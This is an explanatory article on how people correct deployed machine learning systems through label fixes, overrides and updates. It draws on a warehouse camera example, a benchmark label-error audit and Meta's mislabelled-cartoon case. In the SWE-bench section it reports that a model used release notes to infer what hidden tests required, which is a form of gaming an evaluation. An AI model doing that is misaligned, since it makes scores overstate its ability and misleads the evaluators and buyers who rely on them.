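# Human interventions in deployed machine learning systems: correcting labels, overriding decisions and updating data

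## Three ways people correct a machine learning system in use

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a system that tells damaged parcels from sound ones, engineers collect photographs of parcels, label each one as damaged or sound, and run a program that adjusts a mathematical model until its answers match most of the labels. Hospitals use models built this way to flag patients at risk, and police forces use them to read number plates.

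Machine learning models make mistakes, and work before launch cannot remove them all. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a textbook on building machine learning systems, advises designers to think of a model as an unreliable component that may fail at unknown times for unknown reasons. So after a system goes into use, people correct wrong answers in its data, override outputs they disagree with, and bring in newer data. These interventions often help but sometimes make matters worse. They also tend to make it harder to decide who is to blame for an error, because more than one organisation has worked on the system.

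The two most important organisations are the developer and the deployer. The developer builds or trains the system and supplies it. The term for the developer in the European Union's AI Act, which sets legal duties for both organisations, is "provider". The deployer, such as a hospital or county, runs the system in its own work. One firm can be both, as when an online retailer trains a model for its own warehouses. Any question of blame is then between departments of the same firm.

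### From photographs to a working camera

A warehouse might buy a camera system to catch damaged parcels. A camera above a conveyor belt photographs each parcel, and a model scores the photograph for damage. A mechanical arm pushes parcels with high scores into a reject lane, where a worker checks each one on a screen and either confirms the rejection or releases the parcel. The warehouse is the deployer, and the firm that sold it the system is the developer.

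The developer's work started with labels. A label is the answer attached to a data item, here "damaged" or "sound", and it should match the correct answer, known as the ground truth. People have to write rules for whether a creased corner or loose tape counts as damage, and check that the labellers follow them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in its *Statistical accuracy* guidance to put their labelling requirements in writing, train the labellers, and have a procedure for settling disagreements over rare and unusual cases. The ICO also suggests having several people label the same items independently and comparing where they differ.

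Training fits the model to the labelled photographs. What comes out is a score between 0 and 1 for any new photograph, higher when the picture resembles the ones labelled "damaged". A score is not yet a decision. For that, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the arm moves. Say 1,000 parcels pass in a morning, 50 of them damaged and 950 sound:

| Threshold | Damaged parcels the camera rejects (of 50) | Sound parcels the camera rejects (of 950) | False positive rate |
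|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 95 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 19 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 25 | 2 | 0.2% |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system marks as positive. A "positive" is whatever the system looks for, here damage. At a threshold of 0.7, the system marks 19 of the 950 undamaged parcels as damaged, a rate of 2 per cent. Because undamaged parcels far outnumber damaged ones, even this low rate means that 19 of the 59 parcels in the reject lane, about a third, are undamaged. The right threshold depends on how bad a broken delivery is compared with a needless delay, which the warehouse knows more about than the developer does.

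Another common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen damaged parcel a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two damaged parcels score 0.9 and 0.6, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one damaged and one sound parcel, the damaged parcel scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold, so a camera with an excellent AUC can still be useless if its threshold is badly chosen.

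Before launch, the developer writes instructions explaining how to mount and light the camera, which kinds of packaging the training photographs covered, and what the threshold setting does. The ICO also expects a trial run, for instance in "ghost mode". In the warehouse, the camera would score parcels while the arm stayed still, and staff would compare the scores with their own sorting before senior managers signed off the results. After launch, workers review outputs and somebody collects new photographs. Somebody should also monitor the error rates. The ICO recommends setting limits that trigger fresh tests, and saving earlier versions of the model so the organisation can go back to one if performance drifts.

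### What each correction changes

Correcting a label changes the data. If a checker finds a photograph of an undamaged box labeled "damaged" and fixes the label, the training data improve, but the camera system that inspects boxes on the conveyor belt makes the same decisions until someone retrains its model. People also use labels to score models, so a correction can raise or lower the system's measured error rate without changing any of its decisions.

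An override changes one decision but not the model, so however often workers override a mistake, the model is no less likely to repeat it. For example, a worker who sees nothing wrong with a parcel in the reject lane can release it. But *Planning for Mistakes* points out that most models return the same output for the same input, so an identical photograph tomorrow will send another parcel into the same lane.

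An update is any change to the model or data of a system in use, and it affects the system's future decisions. The most common form is retraining, which means fitting the model again on new or corrected data. Moving the decision threshold is also an update, though it takes only a minute and needs no new data.

Which copy of the data people correct also matters. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, from March 2023, has an example close to the warehouse. A wrong address in a customer's live record could make the next delivery fail. The same wrong address in a set of training data, one item among a great many, would barely affect the model's accuracy. (An organisation still may not disregard a customer's request for correction, the ICO adds, just because it thinks the request less important for its purposes.)

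Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight along similar lines in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, and systemic oversight when a system designer watches for falling accuracy over many cases and eventually retrains the model. The people who do these two jobs often work for different employers. The worker in the reject lane sees the mistakes but has to leave retraining to the developer's engineers, who may never see the lane.

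Data links them, and Andersen and Maalej (2023) catalogue ways of building that link in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*. Their "Thumbs Up or Down" pattern gives users a button for correcting an output while they work, and under "Continuous Learning" the developer regularly retrains the model on labelled examples that arise in use. If the warehouse uses both patterns, the worker's release becomes a label of "sound" on that photograph, and next month's retraining includes it. This works only if the software stores the release and the developer can see it. Careless releases also enter the training data, and a model retrained on uncorrected mistakes can get steadily worse, a process called error amplification.

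Overrides in the reject lane also give a biased sample of the system's mistakes, because workers there check only rejected parcels. They never see damaged parcels that the camera lets through, so the warehouse would have to check a random sample from the belt to find any. Andersen and Maalej describe a labour-saving arrangement, "Active Moderation", that has a similar weakness. It sends people only the cases on which the model is uncertain, so they do not see mistakes that the model scored with high confidence.

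### Four explanations for one wrong rejection

Suppose the arm pushes an undamaged parcel into the reject lane, the worker confirms the rejection, and a customer's order arrives a week late. This could happen for several reasons.

The labels may have been wrong. If the labelling rules didn't cover tape, labellers may have marked boxes with wrinkled tape as damaged, and a model fitted to those labels gives wrinkled tape a high score. One wrong label among thousands would hardly matter, but a gap in the rules affects every box of that kind. Whoever ran the labelling, normally the developer, could have fixed this. If the warehouse supplied its own labelled photographs, as some deployers do, then the warehouse made the mistake and the developer missed a chance to catch it before training.

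Alternatively, the threshold may have been wrong. Suppose the developer delivered the camera with the threshold set at 0.7, and a warehouse manager lowered it to 0.5 after a complaint about a smashed vase. The number of undamaged parcels in the reject lane then rises from 19 a morning to 95. The manager could have reversed the change at any time. If the developer had locked the setting, or had never explained it in the instructions, the developer would bear much more of the responsibility.

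New packaging would also make the order late. The warehouse's biggest client switches from brown boxes to grey paper mailers that crumple in normal handling, and the training photographs contain none. This is dataset shift, a change in the world or in data collection that makes current data differ from the training data. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a similar case, in which a driverless train's model detects adults on the track but misses children because its training data included none. Such errors can be concentrated in one group. The same chapter gives the hypothetical example of an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time on average but consistently fails on wheelchair users. Similarly, the warehouse's overall error rate might barely change even though nearly every grey mailer goes to the reject lane. The warehouse knew about the mailers and the developer knew how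 to retrain the model, so a lasting repair needed both. As a stopgap, the warehouse could have had the mailers bypass the camera, and the developer could have built in a check that refers unfamiliar-looking photographs to a person.

Whatever misled the camera, a worker could still have saved the parcel by overriding the rejection, but the mistake may not be the worker's alone. If one worker covers twenty such belts at a threshold of 0.5, that means 2,860 parcels in a four-hour morning, or about one every five seconds. The warehouse decided the staffing, and the developer designed a screen that flashes "DAMAGED" over a photograph the size of a stamp. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that overly frequent prompts lead to notification fatigue, and people click them away blindly. Gaube and colleagues think the most serious failure of badly designed oversight is that it makes people responsible for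 preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

More than one of these explanations can be true. To work out later which ones apply, an investigator needs the labelling rules, the threshold in force that day, the dates when the packaging changed, and a record of what the worker saw and did.

### Too much trust and too little

The worker who confirms a wrong rejection may be showing automation bias, which means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses Mosier and colleagues' formal definition of automation bias, which includes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on bad advice, such as by confirming the rejection of an intact box. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, such as when nobody stops a visibly crushed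 box because the arm did not move.

The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers went from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so expertise reduced the effect but still left a large drop. Because the AI was simulated, the figures measure how doctors respond to supposed machine advice, not error rates in real clinics. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable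 for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion. In work that *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) recommends, Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015 how people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it has proved better than human judgement. Later research found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes from earlier studies that experts are often more averse than other people. A packer with twenty years' experience who has had to release thirty grey mailers before lunch may well start releasing everything, including crushed boxes.

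The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether a worker is using good judgement. A worker who never overrides the camera's decisions may not be paying attention, or the decisions may all be correct. Someone has to recheck a sample of the parcels to find out.

### What the UK regulator expects of reviewers

The ICO's guidance on human review deals with much the same problem. It concerns personal data and decisions about people, so it would cover a system that set the packers' pay from their predicted productivity, but seldom a rejected parcel. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same powers, on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

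The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. Reviewers should have training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. The ICO's 2023 guidance adds that they need the authority to override decisions and confidence that they won't be penalised for it. Organisations should then analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject the system's outputs. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed each case, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated, which triggers extra restrictions and safeguards. The regulator also doubts that a review is meaningful when the reviewer sees only the data that the system used.

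The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026), is stricter about timing and coverage. A person must review a decision before the organisation applies it, while the person can still change it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement, and having designed the system does not count as involvement either. The ICO has yet to settle the final text, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

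The ICO's 2023 guidance suggests that organisations that regularly change decisions after people challenge them should add the corrected decisions to fresh training data, so that similar mistakes become less likely. But reviewers can also introduce errors that "would not have existed otherwise", and the ICO's *Human review* sets out controls against this. Organisations should test the review process on a sample of decisions and be able to re-review or overturn a batch of them, for example after discovering one "rogue" reviewer. They might also run mystery-shopping exercises, giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. The developer and the deployer should keep separate review processes, which in the warehouse would let an investigator tell a careless release in the reject lane from a wrong label applied in the developer's office.

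## An audit of mislabelled data in ten widely used test sets

Developers hold back some of their labelled data from training and use this test set to score the finished model. When many developers score their models on the same public test set, it becomes a benchmark, and buyers can use the scores to compare products. If a test label is wrong, a model loses a point for the right answer and may gain one for the wrong answer.

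Researchers had long known about wrong labels in training data but often assumed that test labels were correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten of the most cited public datasets and estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. A program picked out suspicious labels, and paid workers then looked at the items.

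| Dataset | Contents | Flagged labels that workers checked | Labels they confirmed as wrong | Estimated share of all labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
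| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

QuickDraw has about 50 million items and Amazon Reviews about 10 million, so the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged labels in each. The share of flags they confirmed ranged from 15 per cent on MNIST to 90 per cent on AudioSet, and averaged 51 per cent over the ten datasets.

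### How confident learning finds suspect labels

The program used a method that *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) had described two years earlier. The method compares each label with a model's prediction for the same item and works with any model that gives a probability for each class.

The model must not have trained on the item it is predicting, because it might simply repeat the label it saw. The usual solution is cross-validation. The auditor splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them, has it predict the fourth, and rotates until every item has a prediction. Suppose the developer of the warehouse camera does this with ten photographs of parcels:

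| Parcel | Given label | Probability of "damaged" | Probability of "sound" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | damaged | 0.95 | 0.05 | damaged |
| 2 | damaged | 0.90 | 0.10 | damaged |
| 3 | damaged | 0.85 | 0.15 | damaged |
| 4 | damaged | 0.80 | 0.20 | damaged |
| 5 | damaged | 0.10 | 0.90 | sound |
| 6 | sound | 0.05 | 0.95 | sound |
| 7 | sound | 0.10 | 0.90 | sound |
| 8 | sound | 0.20 | 0.80 | sound |
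| 9 | sound | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| 10 | sound | 0.85 | 0.15 | damaged |

The last column depends on a confidence threshold for each class, which is unrelated to the score at which the warehouse's arm moves. The threshold for "damaged" is the average probability of "damaged" over the parcels that carry that label: (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.72. The same calculation for "sound" gives 0.65. A parcel gets a likely label only if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, it gets the most probable of those classes. Parcel 9 reaches neither, so it gets no likely label. Its probability of "damaged" is 0.55, so an auditor who flagged every disagreement between model and label would have flagged it, but 0.55 is low compared with the probabilities this model usually gives damaged parcels. Separate thresholds help because models are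 often overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

Next, the auditor counts given labels against likely labels:

| | Likely damaged | Likely sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled damaged** | 4 | 1 |
| **Labelled sound** | 1 | 3 |

The second row adds up to only four because parcel 9 has dropped out. Five parcels are labelled "sound", so the auditor scales the row up to a total of five. The 1 becomes 1.25 and the 3 becomes 3.75. The estimated number of wrong labels is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 out of ten.

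Finally, the auditor ranks the items by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Parcel 5 has a margin of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, parcel 10 has −0.70 and parcel 9 has −0.10. The estimate was about two errors, so the auditor sends the two parcels with the lowest margins, 5 and 10, to a person. That person might find that parcel 5 is an intact box, so its label is wrong, and that the "crack" across parcel 10 is a shadow, so its label is right.

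### Why people still have to decide

About half the flags in the real audit were false alarms like parcel 10. Northcutt and colleagues hired the workers through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and showed them each flagged item next to typical examples of the given class and of the class the program suggested. The workers could choose the given label, the suggested one, both or neither. Five workers judged each item separately, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three backed it.

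On ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 labels. A majority preferred the program's suggestion for 1,428 of these, saw both the labelled object and the suggested one in 597, and saw neither in 293. The workers reached no majority on the other 598. If the program had replaced every label it flagged, it would have corrected those 1,428 labels but made 2,524 good ones wrong.

When the workers could not agree on one new label, the researchers left the image out of their corrected scores. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of how well models answer questions about long documents, instead keeps about 95 disputed answers unchanged and lists them, because its makers could not prove those answers wrong.

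Checkers can also agree on a wrong label. One ImageNet picture of a camel spider was wrongly labelled "tick", and the workers changed the label to "scorpion", which is also wrong. The researchers therefore had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for the workers. They initially agreed on only 77 per cent of the images and settled the rest through discussion.

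The program had not flagged about half of the images that the experts reviewed, and 16 per cent of those unflagged images also had label problems. Since the program had not flagged 89 per cent of ImageNet, the researchers estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20 per cent than 6 per cent. More than half of the additional problems were photographs that showed two of the listed objects, so the higher figure depends partly on whether an incomplete label counts as wrong.

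Any audit that checks only suspicious items misses the errors among the rest. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) criticises an earlier check of a program that identified job advertisements for remote work. The checkers drew 1,000 advertisements but read only the 26 that the program had marked as remote, and found that nine were not. They did not read the other 974, so they could not know how many remote jobs the program had missed. They could have estimated that number by reading a random sample of the unmarked advertisements.

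Auditors now often use language models to check labels, with uneven results. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for errors in a test set in which people had marked the better of two AI answers. Of the 450 flagged pairs, one model judge confirmed 191 as errors, at least two of three judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of harder versions of ImageNet, model judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in one of the sets.

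### How the corrections changed the ranking

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 published image models on ImageNet with the old labels and with the corrected ones. The overall ranking hardly changed, but on the 1,428 images with new labels it nearly reversed. On those images, NASNet-large, a big model, fell from first place, matching 19.6 per cent of the old labels, to 29th, matching 66.3 per cent of the new ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last place to first, matching 82.4 per cent of the new labels.

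The researchers suggest that large models are better at learning the labellers' habitual mistakes from the training data, and so repeat them in the test. Alternatively, engineers may have designed the newer models around their scores on the old test labels. The audit did not distinguish between these explanations. Its method may also have exaggerated the reversal, because a ResNet-50 model suggested the corrections, and a model of that type came second on the new labels.

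A buyer choosing between these models for clean photographs could have relied on the old ranking. But the researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if about 9 per cent of the test images were wrongly labelled, instead of 2.9 per cent. They expect many companies' own datasets to contain more labelling errors than the well-known public ones. They report a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, though it rests on only 18 corrected images.

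### Random and systematic errors

Most of the label errors in the 2021 audit were systematic, meaning that they recurred on items of the same kind. For example, labellers are far more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. A random error, such as a tired labeller pressing the wrong key, could happen to any item.

Systematic errors do more harm because a model can learn them. Suppose the warehouse compares two camera models on 1,000 test photographs, 100 of which show sound boxes with wrinkled tape. Each model classifies 810 of the other 900 photographs correctly. Of the 100 boxes with wrinkled tape, model A correctly classifies 90 as sound and model B only 10.

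| | Photographs judged correctly | Score if 100 random labels are wrong | Score if the labels on all 100 taped boxes are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | about 820 | 820 |
| Model B | 820 | about 756 | 900 |

With random errors, both models lose points on some right answers and gain a few on wrong ones. The gap shrinks, but the better model still scores higher. With the systematic error, model B, the worse model, gains 90 points for repeating the labellers' mistake and easily outscores the better one.

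Training data behave in much the same way, which is why labelling rules that don't cover tape do more harm than a single wrong label. (Error amplification can also produce systematic errors.)

Confident learning may not find such an error. During cross-validation the model would learn from the other taped boxes that wrinkled tape means damage, and then predict the same wrong label for this one. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class, but here it depends on the tape. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match well with those that people recognised.

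### Audits of language model tests

The 2021 error rates and the models that the researchers ranked are now out of date. Developers today compare language models on written questions and programming tasks, where the labels are answer keys or software tests that the model's code has to pass. Auditors keep finding mistakes in both the answer keys and the tests.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked parts of fifteen older tests, most of which developers had stopped using because models scored so well on them. They gave every question to several leading models and read each question that at least one model got wrong. One arithmetic question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. In the reading tests, up to 30 per cent of the questions had problems, usually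 because the key left out reasonable answers.

The team corrected wrong answers and removed badly written questions. Faulty questions explained more than half of the models' apparent failures on most of the fifteen tests. But the faults had also hidden real failures, because developers had blamed bad labels for the last few per cent of errors. In a simple question about somebody who stirs coffee with a pen, most of the models still wrongly answered that it was the pen that "got full of ink".

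Error rates vary a great deal with the kind of question. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked part of the exam by hand and found that automatic repair was difficult even when people had already marked the type of each error. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which presents a group of Korean speech tests, found 221 wrong answers among the 5,308 English questions it started from, or 4.2 per cent. Of these, 134 were in a set of 1,000 web questions, partly because correct answers had gone out of date, and only one was in a set of 1,000 reasoning questions. The project corrected the answers when two language models, one reviewing the other, agreed.

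Tests with harder questions are harder to label correctly. Reviewers had only a few minutes to check each of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The research group FutureHouse judged about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam with experts and models. They approved 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, some of which had faults only in the explanation, which does not count towards the score. They left the other 689 undecided and published them with a note of the expertise needed to settle each one.

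Scores rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 33.4 to 43.3 per cent. As in 2021, the overall ranking of the models stayed the same, but their ranking on the repaired questions alone changed. GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first on those questions.

The largest reversal concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after engineers had screened out faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the full set. In one case, the hidden tests require a function named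 "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

Models had also been trained on some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it used the software's release notes to work out what the hidden tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro.

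Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Software flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers examined each one. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken in a parallel review. The best models were already passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests were lax enough to accept incomplete solutions.

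### When a wrong label misleads the buyer

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies decide which coding tools to buy partly on such scores. A company that chose a tool in 2025 for its SWE-bench Verified score could not have known what OpenAI's engineers would find in February 2026. If the tool then performs badly, the company based its purchase on a mistake in test data that somebody else had written and checked.

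The same could happen to the warehouse. If it sees only the scores of 820 and 900, it will buy model B, and undamaged boxes with wrinkled tape will pile up in the reject lane. Its staff will see the rejections but not the labels that made model B look good. The developer holds those labels and could have had a random sample of them checked, so it bears much of the responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign if the developer relied on a public benchmark, because then a third party made the mistake and the developer only passed it on.

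Wrong labels in the training data are even harder for a deployer to trace. Training data attribution methods estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular item had been missing from its training, but a deployer would seldom have the training data needed to run them. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment. They identified developers, rather than users of finished models, as the main group that needs these methods.

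Every large dataset contains errors, so it is more useful to ask whether the developer looked for them and told buyers what it found. Ganhotra wants every published ranking to come with an audit trail, including the results of any label checks, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner part of the data. The audit trail would have let the warehouse ask about the taped boxes before it signed.

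The warehouse can also run both cameras on a few hundred of its own parcels and label the photographs itself. This would quickly reveal model B's errors, unless the warehouse's sorters also count wrinkled tape as damage. In that case the trial would support the wrong choice, and the warehouse would be partly to blame.

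## A wrongly labelled cartoon on Facebook

On Facebook, a wrong label on one image led directly to people's posts being removed, and the label stayed in place even after reviewers had reversed 210 of the removals. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the case. Meta, Facebook's owner, set up the Board to hear appeals against its decisions about posts. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

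In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment on a post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police. It showed three officers with raised batons beating and kicking a person who lay bleeding on the ground. Below them was the motto "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). The comment had three views and no complaints in the 16 months before Meta's software removed it in January 2022.

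The software had matched the cartoon with a copy that a reviewer had mistakenly put in a Media Matching Service bank for criminal organisations. These banks store images that reviewers have already judged. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, this time for breaking its policy on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong because the cartoon broke no rule.

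Meta had removed other users' copies of the cartoon in the same way. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98 per cent), yet the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta did not take it out until the Board took up the case, about a month after the first user's comment was removed. It then also restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on the users' accounts.

### How a media matching bank works

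The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group in Washington, described the likely process in a comment to the Board. Once somebody has chosen an image to block, a program computes its hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The program also computes the hash of each newly uploaded image and compares the two hashes. If they match, the new image is almost certainly a copy. The hashes that Meta probably uses still match after small changes, such as a watermark or a rotation, but adding text across the picture usually prevents a match.

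Each bank serves one policy or part of a policy, and Meta can set it to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning screen or leave them alone. Meta checks only new uploads against some banks. It also checks posts already on the site against others, which would explain how it removed a comment that was 16 months old.

A bank, then, stores human labels and matches copies. It makes no predictions, so it cannot flag a new image that nobody has labelled. It also ignores context, and treats a picture in a news report exactly like the same picture in a threat. A trained classifier, such as the warehouse camera, does make predictions about new images, and a wrong label affects it quite differently:

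| | Media matching bank | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What one wrong label affects | Every copy of that image, and no other image | Usually very little, because the model learns from thousands of labels |
| What happens when somebody deletes the label | The bank stops matching that image at once, though posts already removed stay down until somebody restores them | Nothing, until somebody retrains the model |
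| How to find the label behind a wrong decision | Look up the entry that matched | Often impractical, because many labels shaped the decision |

A bank is therefore much easier to repair. Deleting one entry would have stopped all further removals of the cartoon, without retraining a model or searching for suspect labels.

Meta also uses classifiers, for which the Board has asked for a different kind of correction. In a case about a video from Sudan, it recommended that Meta audit the training data of a classifier for identifying support for dangerous organisations, to check whether the examples covered enough languages, dialects, regions and conflicts. Meta was still working on the audit at the end of 2024 and listed it as complete in its report on the second half of 2025.

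### Why the successful appeals left the label in place

In each successful appeal, a reviewer overrode the software by deciding that one removed post broke no rule and restoring it. The cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software kept removing other copies, and the people who posted them had to appeal too. Reviewers decided 210 times that a post containing the cartoon was acceptable, but nobody used these decisions to reconsider whether the cartoon belonged in the bank.

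Meta had safeguards at both ends of this process. Two reviewers had to agree on an image before it could enter this kind of bank, under a procedure called Dynamic Multi-Review. If the procedure ran as Meta described, two people made the same mistake about the cartoon, just as the paid workers in the 2021 label audit agreed that a camel spider was a scorpion.

The other safeguard was a set of automatic alerts, one of which flagged banked images with many successful appeals. Around the time the user's comment disappeared, the removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for re-examining it.

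The alert could have come after only five appeals. Suppose reviewers wrongly grant one appeal in ten against images that do belong in the bank. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the first five appeals against such an image all succeed is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Even if a bank held 300,000 such images and each had drawn five appeals, only about three would set off a false alert, and each of those would need one extra review. Of the 215 appeals against the cartoon, 210 succeeded, so the chance that the first five all succeeded and set off the alert was about 89 per cent.

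The share of appeals that succeed is a better sign of a wrong label than the number of appeals. Supporters of a banned group could file thousands of appeals over its logo, but reviewers would reject nearly all of them.

Even a high rate of successful appeals does not always mean that the label is wrong. A photograph of a massacre may be propaganda in one post and journalism in another, so many appeals could succeed even though the image breaks the rules in other posts. In that case, it is better to have the bank send matches to a reviewer instead of deleting them. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted Meta to automatically remove only the worst material, which breaks the rules in every context.

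Like the checks in the warehouse's reject lane, appeals reveal only wrongful removals, because people whose violent images stay up have no reason to appeal. An image with few copies may never draw five appeals, even if its label is wrong.

The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed correcting labels more directly, by letting moderators and users challenge an image's inclusion in a bank. For users to do this, Meta would have to tell them that their post had matched a bank. A single appeal could then have removed the cartoon's label.

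### The Board's recommendations and Meta's replies

The Board published its decision in September 2022 with three recommendations. It asked Meta to reassess any banked image that drew many appeals if a high share of them succeeded, to set a time limit for removing wrongly banked images from the banks, and to publish figures on how often banks contain such images, broken down by policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed in part to the reassessments. It said that most banks already had alerts for spikes in appeals, and that operations staff who received an alert would review the images and remove any that did not belong. They would also move harmless images to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies from removal. This is safer than just deleting the entry, because another reviewer could later bank the same cartoon again.

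Meta also expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". It pauses action against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. It works much like the five-appeal test above, except that the removals stop before anyone has reviewed the image. Meta was also testing a "hygiene sweep" to find patterns in the causes of wrongful removals.

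Some teams were building a tool to distinguish reviewers' mistakes from technical faults, which can do damage on a much larger scale. Correcting labels would not have helped with a bug in Meta's matching technology, for example. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that in the first quarter of 2022 Meta restored more than 413,000 items that it had wrongly flagged because of the bug.

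Meta again agreed in part, this time on time limits. Staff on some established banks already pulled out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. But different teams ran the banks for different purposes, so Meta expected to keep a separate standard for each bank.

Meta refused to publish error rates for each policy. It argued that figures for the banks alone would be misleading because matching is one part of a larger system in which a later step may correct an earlier error. In this case, the later step helped only people who appealed, and everyone else's posts stayed down until the Board intervened. The final outcome matters most to users, but it is little help in finding which bank needs repair. The Board had complained that without figures for each policy, Meta could not tell where its banks worked well or badly.

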